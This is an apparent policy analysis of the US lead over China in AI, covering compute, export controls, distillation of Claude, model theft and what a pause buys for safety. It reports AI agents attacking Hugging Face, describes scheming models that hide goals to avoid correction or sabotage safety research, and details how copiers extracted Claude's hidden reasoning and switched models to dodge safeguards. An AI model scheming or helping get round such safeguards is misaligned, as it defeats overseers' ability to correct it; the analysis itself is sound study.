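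The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind. CAISI tested the model in April 2026, combined benchmark scores from several fields into one measure of capability, and compared the best public models from each country over time.

Epoch AI got a similar result from its own index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That average can hide a recent change. Epoch AI has measured a four-month gap since January 2026, but that gap is between open-weight and closed models, regardless of country.

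According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware, the software maker Mozilla also estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind. In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the American companies' lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In May, Anthropic said only that the lead was at least several months and that all such estimates were uncertain.

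The American testing centre has also run preliminary tests on Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in the summer of 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts. The follower may therefore have a harmful ability earlier than the average gap suggests.

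### Why the estimates differ

Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a new Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. Researchers therefore have to decide which American model to measure the gap from. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to choose.

Suppose the best American model scored 145 on some index in January and 150 in May, and a Chinese model scores 147 in September. Counting from the January model gives a gap of eight months, which is too long because the Americans passed 147 some time after January. Counting from the May model gives four months, which is too short if they were improving steadily in between. A line fitted through the two American scores reaches 147 in mid-February, which makes the gap a little over six months. scaling01 preferred this last method, but the same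 three scores can give a gap of anywhere from four to eight months.

Most estimates also use release dates, although companies finish models some time before releasing them. If an American company spends three months testing a finished model and a Chinese company spends one, the American company's lead is two months longer than the gap between the release dates.

Comparisons of public models also miss models that companies hold back, such as Claude Mythos Preview in April and the research model in OpenAI's ExploitGym test. Outsiders know less about what Chinese companies hold back, but Anthropic noted that these companies seem to be moving away from open-weight releases. If their best models become closed, a comparison that includes only open-weight Chinese models will make the American lead look longer than it is.

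The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. A company can train a model on material that resembles a well-known benchmark, and the model will then do better on that benchmark than on other work. If Chinese companies do this more than American ones, the real gap is longer than the measured one. New models can also attract more attention than their abilities justify. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and found that it was the best Chinese model at that point, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

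Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives Stanford University's April figure as 2.7%, and in October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. These figures seem to come from different measures, since the gap probably didn't double between April and June and then halve by October. Only Bloomberg's series is therefore good evidence of a trend.

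The same gap in scores also gives a government less time if models start improving faster. At twice the present speed, the four-month gap Epoch AI estimates would be a two-month lead.

The eight-month estimate is for a Chinese model from the spring. Kimi K3 is newer, so a government deciding how much of its lead to spend on safety would be safer assuming that lead is four months.

### The compute advantage

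Estimates of the American compute advantage vary even more than estimates of the lead, mostly because they measure different things. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compared each country's share of compute capacity, regardless of what companies used it for. The Hudson Institute cited estimates of each side's annual chip production, measured in Nvidia B300 equivalents.

| US compute for each unit of Chinese compute | What it counts | Source |
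|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Total capacity in 2025 (77% against 12%) | RAND |
| About 7 | Total capacity in 2026 | Freedom Frequency |
| About 9 | Total AI compute in 2026 | Parrack |
| About 10 | Combined speed of all chips in late 2025 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 43 to 111 | Production in 2026: 6.89 million American chips against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei | Hudson Institute |

China has far more compute than Huawei's chips alone would provide, because Chinese companies also buy American chips, smuggle them and rent them in other countries. If China could get only the chips it makes itself, the American advantage would grow every year.

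Huawei has trouble making more chips because it doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But it expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei by then, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. If Huawei matched Nvidia's supply by smuggling in 10 times as much memory as it gets domestically, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute.

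American companies are also spending much more. Brookings reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had about five times China's compute but would lead by only three to six months, because American chips are divided among many competing companies. Copying also helps Chinese companies keep up with less compute.

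### From compute to research speed

Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, based his October 2026 case for pacing mainly on the compute advantage. He first argued that a slower pace might lose little time, because going fast also causes delays. OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier company might have avoided some of that. The delays he listed could offset a slowdown of a few weeks or months, but not one of a year.

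Parrack then estimated how much the extra compute speeds up research. The nine-to-one ratio compares two countries, so he used a smaller ratio, about 3.5 to one, to compare a leading American company with a Chinese counterpart. More compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at the same time, but research doesn't speed up in proportion because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimated that 3.5 times the compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast if both companies had equally capable models.

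The square root of 3.5 is 1.87, so his estimate implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. To double its speed, a company would need four times the compute. More generally, if *a* measures the return on extra compute, then

relative speed = (relative compute)^*a*

and Parrack's figures imply that *a* is about 0.5. The table below shows how an American company with 3.5 times the compute would do at lower returns, assuming that its Chinese rival learns nothing from it. One month of progress means what the rival achieves in a month.

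| Return (*a*) | American research speed | Lead gained in a year | Time to make up 3 lost months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.87 times | 10.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 0.4 | 1.65 times | 7.8 months | 4.6 months |
| 0.3 | 1.46 times | 5.5 months | 6.6 months |
| 0.2 | 1.28 times | 3.4 months | 10.5 months |
| 0.1 | 1.13 times | 1.6 months | 22.5 months |

At Parrack's rate, an American company that fell three months behind could catch up within about three months, but at a return of 0.2 it would need most of a year.

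One part of the argument holds at any return. Two companies that are equally good at research and have the same compute work at the same speed, so the American company could keep pace with its rival on about 29% of its research compute (one part in 3.5) and use the other 71% for safety and security. Parrack also suggested using twice as much research compute as China, to keep extending the lead. That would add about five months a year at a return of 0.5, or about three at 0.3.

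But if American companies already did research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should be growing by about 10 months a year, and it isn't. The average gap since 2023 is seven months, and most estimates for 2026 are not much longer. Either extra compute is worth less than Parrack thinks, or Chinese companies are making up the difference in other ways, such as copying. He could reply that compute will matter more once AI models do more of the research themselves, which he expects. In that case, his 1.9 figure is a forecast that the past three years can't confirm.

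The difference matters a lot for proposals such as *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which would limit the research that makes models more capable to 15% of a company's compute. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for this research. They estimated that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, by about a year.

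If the Chinese rival also uses 64% and doesn't slow down, the American company's research compute would fall from 3.5 times its rival's to about 0.8 times. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, the American company would then work about 9% more slowly than its rival and lose about one month of its lead a year, so the United States could keep the cap for several years without losing its lead.

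Suppose the two companies are advancing at the same speed today, as the steady gap suggests. Cutting research compute from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the American company's speed. If the rival continued as before, the lead would shrink by about six months a year and might disappear within a year. But if the rival has been keeping up by copying, it would slow down too, so how much of the lead is lost depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American work.

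Parrack also claimed that a country with nine times the compute can run about nine times as many AI workers, whether in companies or in cyber defence. He thought the ratio could be even higher. If China put half of its one unit of compute into research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 of its nine units left for everything else against China's half unit, a ratio of 17 to one. If four American companies each matched it, the ratio would be 14 to one.

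### China pools its compute

Parrack's figure of 3.5 compares one company with another. He also considered what would happen if China combined its compute while the United States couldn't. The effect depends on how much of America's compute the leading company has.

If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, an American company with a quarter of its country's compute has 2.25 times as much as a single project using all of China's. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, that company would do research 1.5 times as fast. A company with a tenth of American compute would have only 0.9 times as much as the Chinese project. An American company needs at least a ninth of its country's compute to match the Chinese project.

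Chinese companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and the government would have to take chips away from that work to pool them. The United States could respond by pooling its own companies' compute, as the President does in *AI 2027*, but only if the companies agreed or the government was willing to force them. Pooling by China would therefore shrink the American advantage considerably, but would eliminate it only if American chips were spread very thinly.

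### Export controls fail

Chip sales could do more damage than pooling because they increase China's total compute. From October 2022, American companies needed a licence to send cutting-edge AI chips to China, and the government refused by default. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump loosened this policy in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, with the Commerce Department judging each case and the government taking 25% of the revenue.

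The US government approved the sale of about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million, and it is unclear how many of the approved chips reached China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

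These numbers are large compared with China's own production. By Nvidia's specifications, an H200 computes roughly a quarter as fast as a B300. If all the approved chips were as fast as an H200 and all arrived, they would equal about 220,000 B300s, more than the highest estimate of Huawei's output for the whole of 2026. The full 3.4 million would equal about 850,000 B300s.

Other chips reach China illegally. Pensalwar and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies and the Chinese military have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Their article is an opinion piece, however, and Nvidia's chief executive told Congress on December 1 that the company had broken no trade laws. The controversy made Congress more willing to act. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes a growing consensus for limits after allegations that a businesswoman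 with ties to Nvidia had spied for China.

The government closed part of the rental loophole on November 19, when a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect. The bureau announced the rule as a way to stop companies using foreign datacentres to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any datacentre in the world if it knows that the datacentre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

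The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Linked datacentres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a large job across several connected sites. Datacentres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that people there will send the chips on to China. There is an exception to this requirement for American companies.

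Congress is close to going further. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. The main chip bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the government would still allow into China case by case. Another proposal before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make companies track their advanced chips to prevent smuggling.

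The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China that year and nobody smuggled any. If the government instead approved the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below four.

These ratios cover only one year's new chips, so the total advantage would change more slowly. But if the total fell from nine to four, and a leading American company's advantage fell in proportion, it would drop from 3.5 to about 1.6. Assuming research speed grows with the square root of compute, the company's research would then be only 1.25 times as fast as its rival's. If the total fell to two, which Scott Alexander thought large chip sales might cause, the American company would have less compute than its rival and work about 12% more slowly. Parrack's argument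 would then fail, because the United States would no longer have the spare compute that he wants to spend on safety. Anyone who accepts his argument has a strong reason to oppose large chip sales.

### The United States loses the lead by accident

The United States might also slow down too much because it overestimates its lead, for example if a Chinese company has a strong model that it hasn't released.

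With enough extra compute, the United States could recover. At a square-root return, making up a three-month deficit would take about three and a half months. It would take just as long if research sped up fivefold at some threshold, as in the earlier example, as long as both countries got the same boost. But the gap would be much more serious while it lasted, because China would cross the threshold first. Before the American company crossed it, China would make progress that would have taken about eight months at the old pace. At a return of 0.3, that figure would be about ten months, and catching up would take more than six.

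Whether the United States could safely wait that long depends on what China could do with a better model in the meantime. More copies of a slightly worse model can make up for some of the difference. If each copy succeeds at a task one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did in the simulated attack, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent copies succeeds. That helps someone searching for software flaws to fix, but is less useful for defending a network, because a defender has to stop every attack.

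Recovery also requires American companies to return to full speed quickly. A company that has moved its chips to serving customers may have contracts to keep, and its researchers will need time to prepare large training runs. If either delays the company by two months, and it makes no progress in that time, a three-month deficit grows to five months before it starts to catch up.

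## How much followers depend on the leader

*Diffusion* is the spread of a leader's capabilities to others through copying, theft, publication or independent rediscovery. It keeps the American lead short, but as Kokotajlo argued, it also means slowing the United States slows China. The number of extra months this gives the United States depends on how much of China's progress comes from the United States.

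### The "America First" argument

*America First*, by a writer for the newsletter mtslive, argued shortly after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that two claims about China are in tension. People often warn that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down, and sometimes the same people complain that Chinese companies make progress by copying American models. The writer reasoned that a company that needs a stronger model to copy can keep up with the frontier but may not be able to overtake it. If so, the United States could slow AI progress everywhere by slowing its own companies, without a treaty.

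The writer called this speculation. The evidence was mostly "a few interesting tweets", including a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of how much Moonshot's Kimi K3 owed to American models. The writer acknowledged that Chinese companies had invented techniques that American ones now use. The writer also asked for a measure of how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models.

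The writer suggested that American companies could release new abilities more slowly while still improving their models internally. This would slow the followers and protect the lead, but it wouldn't give the companies more time to make their own models safe. Unreleased models can also be dangerous, as one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

### A formula for the extra time

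Suppose a follower stays a steady L months behind the leader, so both make one month of progress per month. A share d of the follower's progress comes from the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the follower loses that share and makes only 1 − d months of progress per month. It then catches up after

L / (1 − d) months.

With a six-month lead and d = 0.5, the leader can stop for 12 months before the follower draws level.

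The formula connects two gaps that scaling01 distinguishes. The first, which benchmarks measure, is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The second, which a government planning a slowdown needs to know, is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The AI Futures Project estimated that China was four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. For the formula to give 12 months, d must be two thirds if the first gap is four months, and one third if it is eight.

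| Lead | d = 0 | d = 1/3 | d = 1/2 | d = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 8 months | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |

A leader that slows down can give up as much progress as one that stops. If d = 0.5 and the leader ran at half speed, the follower would run at 75% of its normal speed. The follower would then gain a quarter of a month every month, so a six-month lead would last two years. In that time the leader would give up 12 months of progress, the same as if it had stopped for a year.

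A leader that overestimates d can pause for too long and fall behind. Suppose a leader with a six-month lead believes that d is two thirds and pauses for 18 months. If d is really one third, the follower makes 12 months of progress during the pause and ends up six months ahead.

The formula also leaves out some things that would shorten the delay. A follower needs time to turn an American advance into its own model, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as a rough figure for the training run alone. If the leader stopped, the follower could therefore continue at full speed for about three months on what it had already copied. With a six-month lead and d = 0.5, it would catch up after nine months instead of 12. Existing American models would probably stay on the market too, so Chinese companies could keep learning from them.

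The value of d also depends on whether American companies slow down together. If only one does, Chinese companies can copy the others. d describes how much help a follower uses now, which may be more than it needs. If the follower can find a substitute for that help, d will fall during the slowdown.

However, copying doesn't help a follower much once it has caught up. With d = 0.5, a leader that fell three months behind and returned to full speed could catch up in about six months, even without copying the new leader.

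### What Chinese companies copied in 2026

The best-documented form of copying is distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's response. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes larger campaigns.

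| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

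As of February, Anthropic had traced a total of about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. At the July rate, DeepSeek would have made that many in about four hours. The real growth could be smaller, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting these campaigns. Not every exchange became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training.

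The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, coding and using software tools. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then used the results to help train several of its Qwen models. Anthropic normally hides Claude's full reasoning behind a coded reference. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, then opened new sessions and got Claude to turn the references back into the original text.

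Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs. An American pause wouldn't end this kind of help, because the existing version of Claude could still provide it.

The copying campaigns target the best available model. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. When safeguards on Claude Fable 5 hindered Zhipu's attempt to copy cybersecurity skills, Zhipu's staff moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which are not available to the public.

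NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes the strongest claim about dependence. It names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of their development rather than a supplement. It also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

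The agencies inferred this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of how much the companies wanted the data but not of how much it improved their models. Their account is also imprecise in places. For example, they listed GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after the original R1.

### What the copying is worth

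Distillation can help a lot with one skill and little with another. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model on maths problems. Before training, it solved less than 1% of a set of school-level word problems. Training on questions and answers raised this to about 3%, and training on worked solutions from leading commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On a harder set, the model reached 11% with questions and answers alone and between 12% and 16% with worked solutions.

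Epoch AI looked for distillation's effect on a model's overall ability and found patchy evidence. It guessed that distillation lets a company match a stronger model with several times less compute, but doubted that it could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. This estimate is about the compute needed to build a model, so it doesn't translate directly into d. Epoch AI also warned that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

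The volume of data is large enough to matter. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges from February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. DeepSeek used only about 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of R1's training in which the model learned to imitate good answers.

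CNAS argued that Chinese companies wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. But they might do it only because it is cheaper than the alternatives, in which case losing access to the leader's models would raise their costs without slowing them much.

### What Chinese companies can do alone

Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, made that argument in detail in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. American companies pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, then train models on the results. Chinese companies get much of the same benefit more cheaply by copying American models. If they lost access to those models, they could hire Chinese experts.

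He also argued that the largest improvements come later in training, through reinforcement learning. At that stage a model attempts many problems, the developer checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever worked. Because the model has to learn from its own attempts, another model's transcripts help mainly before this stage, by teaching it to solve some problems. DeepSeek showed that a company can do without them when it trained one version of R1 with no copied reasoning, though the method was less efficient.

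Beren is probably too confident that reinforcement learning would be unaffected. Checking a sum is easy, but grading a large piece of software may take a very capable model. CNAS lists such grading among the uses of American models, and Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude for it.

How quickly Chinese companies could replace American data is also unclear. CNAS cited China's underdeveloped expert-data industry as a sign of dependence. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had heard that such an industry was emerging, though with far less money than Anthropic spends.

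In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert argued that distillation helped K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". Moonshot reported that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into ability. Mowshowitz gave distillation more credit in *On Kimi K3*, writing that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, was clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story". He thought K3's size might explain most of its improvement.

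Test scores alone can't show how much followers depend on the leader. The think tank SCSP makes this point in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, using Epoch AI's index. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November. Copying may have helped close the gap, but so did Chinese engineering.

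A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without American data. CNAS estimated that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. A slowdown by the leader would provide some evidence, because Chinese progress should also slow if d is large. However, the effect might take months to appear, and the leader would be using up its lead meanwhile.

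Even if distillation contributes little, d is probably above zero, because followers also learn from published research and from staff who change companies. But nobody has shown that d is as high as two thirds. A government that had to choose now would be safer assuming a value of about one third, at which a four-month lead becomes six months.

### Cutting off access

The United States could also try to stop the copying without slowing down. If it succeeded and d came entirely from copying, the follower's speed would fall to 1 − d while the leader continued at full speed. With d = 0.5, the lead would grow by six months each year.

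In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubted that this was possible. Chinese companies reach American models through a grey market that also serves students, programmers and hobbyists. Sellers set up accounts in bulk, get around identity checks and hide where requests come from. They charge as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price, partly because they can sell records of customers' conversations to AI companies. Uren expected anything short of an outright ban to have limited effect because the market is profitable and adapts quickly.

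American companies can make copying harder by hiding more of their models' reasoning, or they can keep their best models private. Either would slow followers but leave ordinary customers somewhat worse off. A waiting period could help followers, because they might be able to copy a new model before its developer could use it for AI research.

### Stealing the model itself

Stealing a model's *weights*, the trained numbers that make it up, gives the thief all of its abilities, while distillation copies only some. Parrack therefore argued that the American lead can't be relied on until companies improve their security. A stolen model could remove most of the lead overnight, although China would still have fewer chips to run it on and to train its successor.

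RAND researchers judged in a 2024 report, cited by Parrack, that the leading companies weren't on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help. According to CNAS, companies have invested heavily in protecting model weights from hackers and dishonest employees. But in August 2026 the AI Futures Project still thought American companies were far from secure against a state.

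Attackers have also improved since 2024. Anthropic described a group with links to Russian espionage whose AI agents kept rewriting its malware until security software no longer detected it. In another case, criminals went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Defenders now have less time to notice an attack, though these cases don't prove that anyone could steal a frontier model. OpenAI took days to link its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. A company that missed a theft for that long, or never found out, might keep spending time on safety as if it still had its lead.

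This is why racing can shorten the usable lead. Suppose a company can build a dangerous model in 12 months at full speed but needs 15 months to make its security good enough to stop a state. If it races, the model is exposed for three months, and China may get it almost as soon as the company does. If it takes the extra three months and d = 0.5, China gains only a month and a half, so a six-month lead shrinks to four and a half. Waiting leaves the longer lead on average if the chance of theft during those three months is above 25%. With d = 0, the chance would have to be above 50%. More generally, waiting is better when

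chance of theft > (1 − d) × months of delay ÷ L.

This assumes that a theft would wipe out the whole lead and that the company finishes its security work on time. Slowing down doesn't improve security by itself, and the AI Futures Project's argument depends on companies "sprinting" to strengthen it during the slowdown. The company's current model also remains exposed during that work. If China steals it, a company working at full speed may soon have a better model, while one that has slowed down will take longer to regain a lead.

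### Open-weight releases

When a developer releases an open-weight model, followers can get the weights without stealing them. The security agencies list OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b among the American models that Moonshot used for distillation. A country that wants to spend its lead on safety therefore has a reason to limit open releases by its own companies, at least at the frontier.

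China's best open models overtook America's in late 2024 and have stayed ahead, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). These releases help Chinese companies learn from one another. Once one company has copied an American skill, the rest can copy it from its open models without using the grey market. American companies can study the same models, so a leader that has slowed down can recover some of what it gave up.

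SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compares how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new era of AI. The time has halved with each era. If this continues, a breakthrough will soon give its inventor only a brief head start. Epoch AI tracked models' overall ability instead and found a roughly constant lag. Both could be right if companies copy each breakthrough faster while new ones arrive more often.

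Open releases also spread dangerous abilities well beyond China. When a Chinese company releases its model's weights, the United States has to worry about criminals and other governments using the model, as well as the company and the Chinese government. Anthropic found that a model distilled from Claude can gain dangerous skills in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't transfer with the skills.

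Lambert called the gap between open and closed models a "natural buffer" that gives society time to prepare. He thought that openly releasing a model like Claude Mythos in July 2026 would have done relatively little harm, but that the same wouldn't be true of stronger models. That month, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. If China keeps that commitment, the American lead over China is also roughly how long it will take everyone else to get similar abilities.

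Open models could slow the American companies as well. Lambert agreed with Dean Ball that cheap open models reduce the profits of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving them less money to build the next generation of models. Profits would fall further during a long American slowdown, because customers would have less reason to pay for closed models once they could download something as good. The companies could then have less money for safety research during the slowdown and for returning to full speed afterwards.

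## What extra months buy in safety

The United States could perhaps pause AI development for six to twelve months before China caught up. The pause would be worthwhile only if it let safety researchers finish work that they couldn't have finished while development continued at full speed.

### The work a pause makes room for

In the alignment roadmap for Plan C, the company pauses when its models could take over the research, and then has to find out whether it can trust them to do it.

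The main obstacle is *scheming*, in which a model hides its goals and behaves well so that nobody will correct it. Ordinary tests don't help much, because a scheming model will try to pass them. Researchers therefore practise on stand-ins, such as a model trained to scheme, or a harmless model with a similar pattern of behaviour, like expressing conservative views only to users it takes for conservatives. They try out ways to detect and remove the behaviour, then hope that the same methods work on a real schemer. The roadmap warns that a model trained to scheme may be so unlike a natural schemer that none of the findings carry over. Catching and studying a real schemer would give better evidence.

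The company is still using its models during this work, so it also has to limit the damage they could do. The roadmap's first priority is to stop models from planting hidden behaviour in their successors, and its second is to stop models from sabotaging safety research.

If the researchers become confident that a model isn't scheming, the remaining work looks more like normal engineering. They test how the model behaves, train away the faults they find, and hold back some tests to check that the improvement extends to situations the training didn't cover.

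Building the tests could take up most of the effort. That work can start before the pause, so a company that prepares gets more out of each month. But according to the roadmap, a few months probably won't make the company safe, and the most likely result of following the plan is arguably still that misaligned AI takes over.

### Three, six or twelve months

There is little direct evidence of how long these jobs take. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on August 26, 2026, five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which a company would need to know to fix the cause, so five weeks is probably too short for a full diagnosis.

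If the fault comes from the early stages of training, the company may have to train a new model. At Epoch AI's rough figure of three months for the training run, plus six weeks for testing, one round of diagnosis, retraining and testing lasts nearly six months. On those assumptions, the extra time might go as follows:

| Extra time | What could fit | What probably couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Diagnosing one fault and retraining the last stages of a model | Training a new model from the start |
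| 6 months | One full round of diagnosis, retraining and testing | A second attempt if the first repair fails |
| 12 months | Two full rounds | The several redesigns that Kokotajlo expects |

A company could do better by working on several repairs at once, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, though OpenBrain's AI researchers are far better than today's. A pause would free up some chips and people for this. In the company pause that Irving favours, staff who had been improving capabilities would move to alignment and product work.

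AI models can already do some safety work very quickly, such as the security repairs to Firefox, where it is fairly easy to check whether a patch works. Checking whether a model has given up a hidden goal is much harder, so AI help may not speed up alignment nearly as much.

Companies could measure in advance how long it takes to find and remove a model's hidden aim. One team could plant an aim in a model, and another team could try to find it and train it out without being told what it was. If that took two weeks, a six-month pause would look much more useful than if it took four months. The test would be easier than the real problem if models that develop hidden aims on their own hide them better than models with planted ones.

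### From 75% to 40%

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much a slowdown might reduce the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposed that at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to beating top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It put the chance of takeover at 75% at that speed, and at around 40% if the government limited the risk that companies could take while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group offered these figures as an example, based on judgement rather than simulation. It said it was highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of alignment.

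The 40% is the basis for the group's limit of 1% per company per month, and the arithmetic holds up. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each one carries the same independent risk *r*, then

1 − (1 − *r*)^54 = 0.40,

which gives *r* = 0.94%. The same calculation for a 75% risk gives 2.5%, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by almost two thirds.

However, the journey takes 18 months only at full speed. If a slowdown adds a year, there are 90 company-months, and *r* has to fall to 0.57% to keep the total risk at 40%. A 1% limit over that longer period would allow a total risk of about 60%, so the slowdown would achieve less than half of the promised reduction.

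A monthly limit can also make a slow company look safer than it is. If companies took 46 months over the journey, they could meet the 1% limit and still run a 75% risk overall. A regulator would need to limit the total risk as well as the monthly risk.

The calculation treats the companies' risks as independent. If all three use similar methods, they may fail for the same reason, which would make the total risk lower. In the extreme case where they would all fail in the same month, a 1% limit over 18 months would allow a total of about 17%.

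### More compute instead of more months

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking chips from customers increases safety research without delaying new capabilities. Taking them from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but the company then spends longer exposed to the danger at each capability level.

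In the model, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same change cuts it to 14%. The best rule Gan tested, which also took compute from capability research, improved on these results by less than one percentage point. So in this model almost all of the benefit comes from extra safety compute, which a company could get without giving up any of its lead.

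That result challenges the case for slowing down, but it depends on how much compute helps safety research. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger later. If researchers mainly need time to think, or need to watch a model for months before its faults appear, more chips would help less. Gan also assumed the 75% and 25% figures, so the model can't show which is closer to the truth.

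### A delay in one step

A rule that holds up one part of AI development for 60 days may delay dangerous AI by more or less than that. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested Amodei's proposed waiting period on the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. Lifland used the project's modelling to estimate the effect on earlier milestones.

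| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days before a new model may do AI research | About 2 months to the full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to that of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
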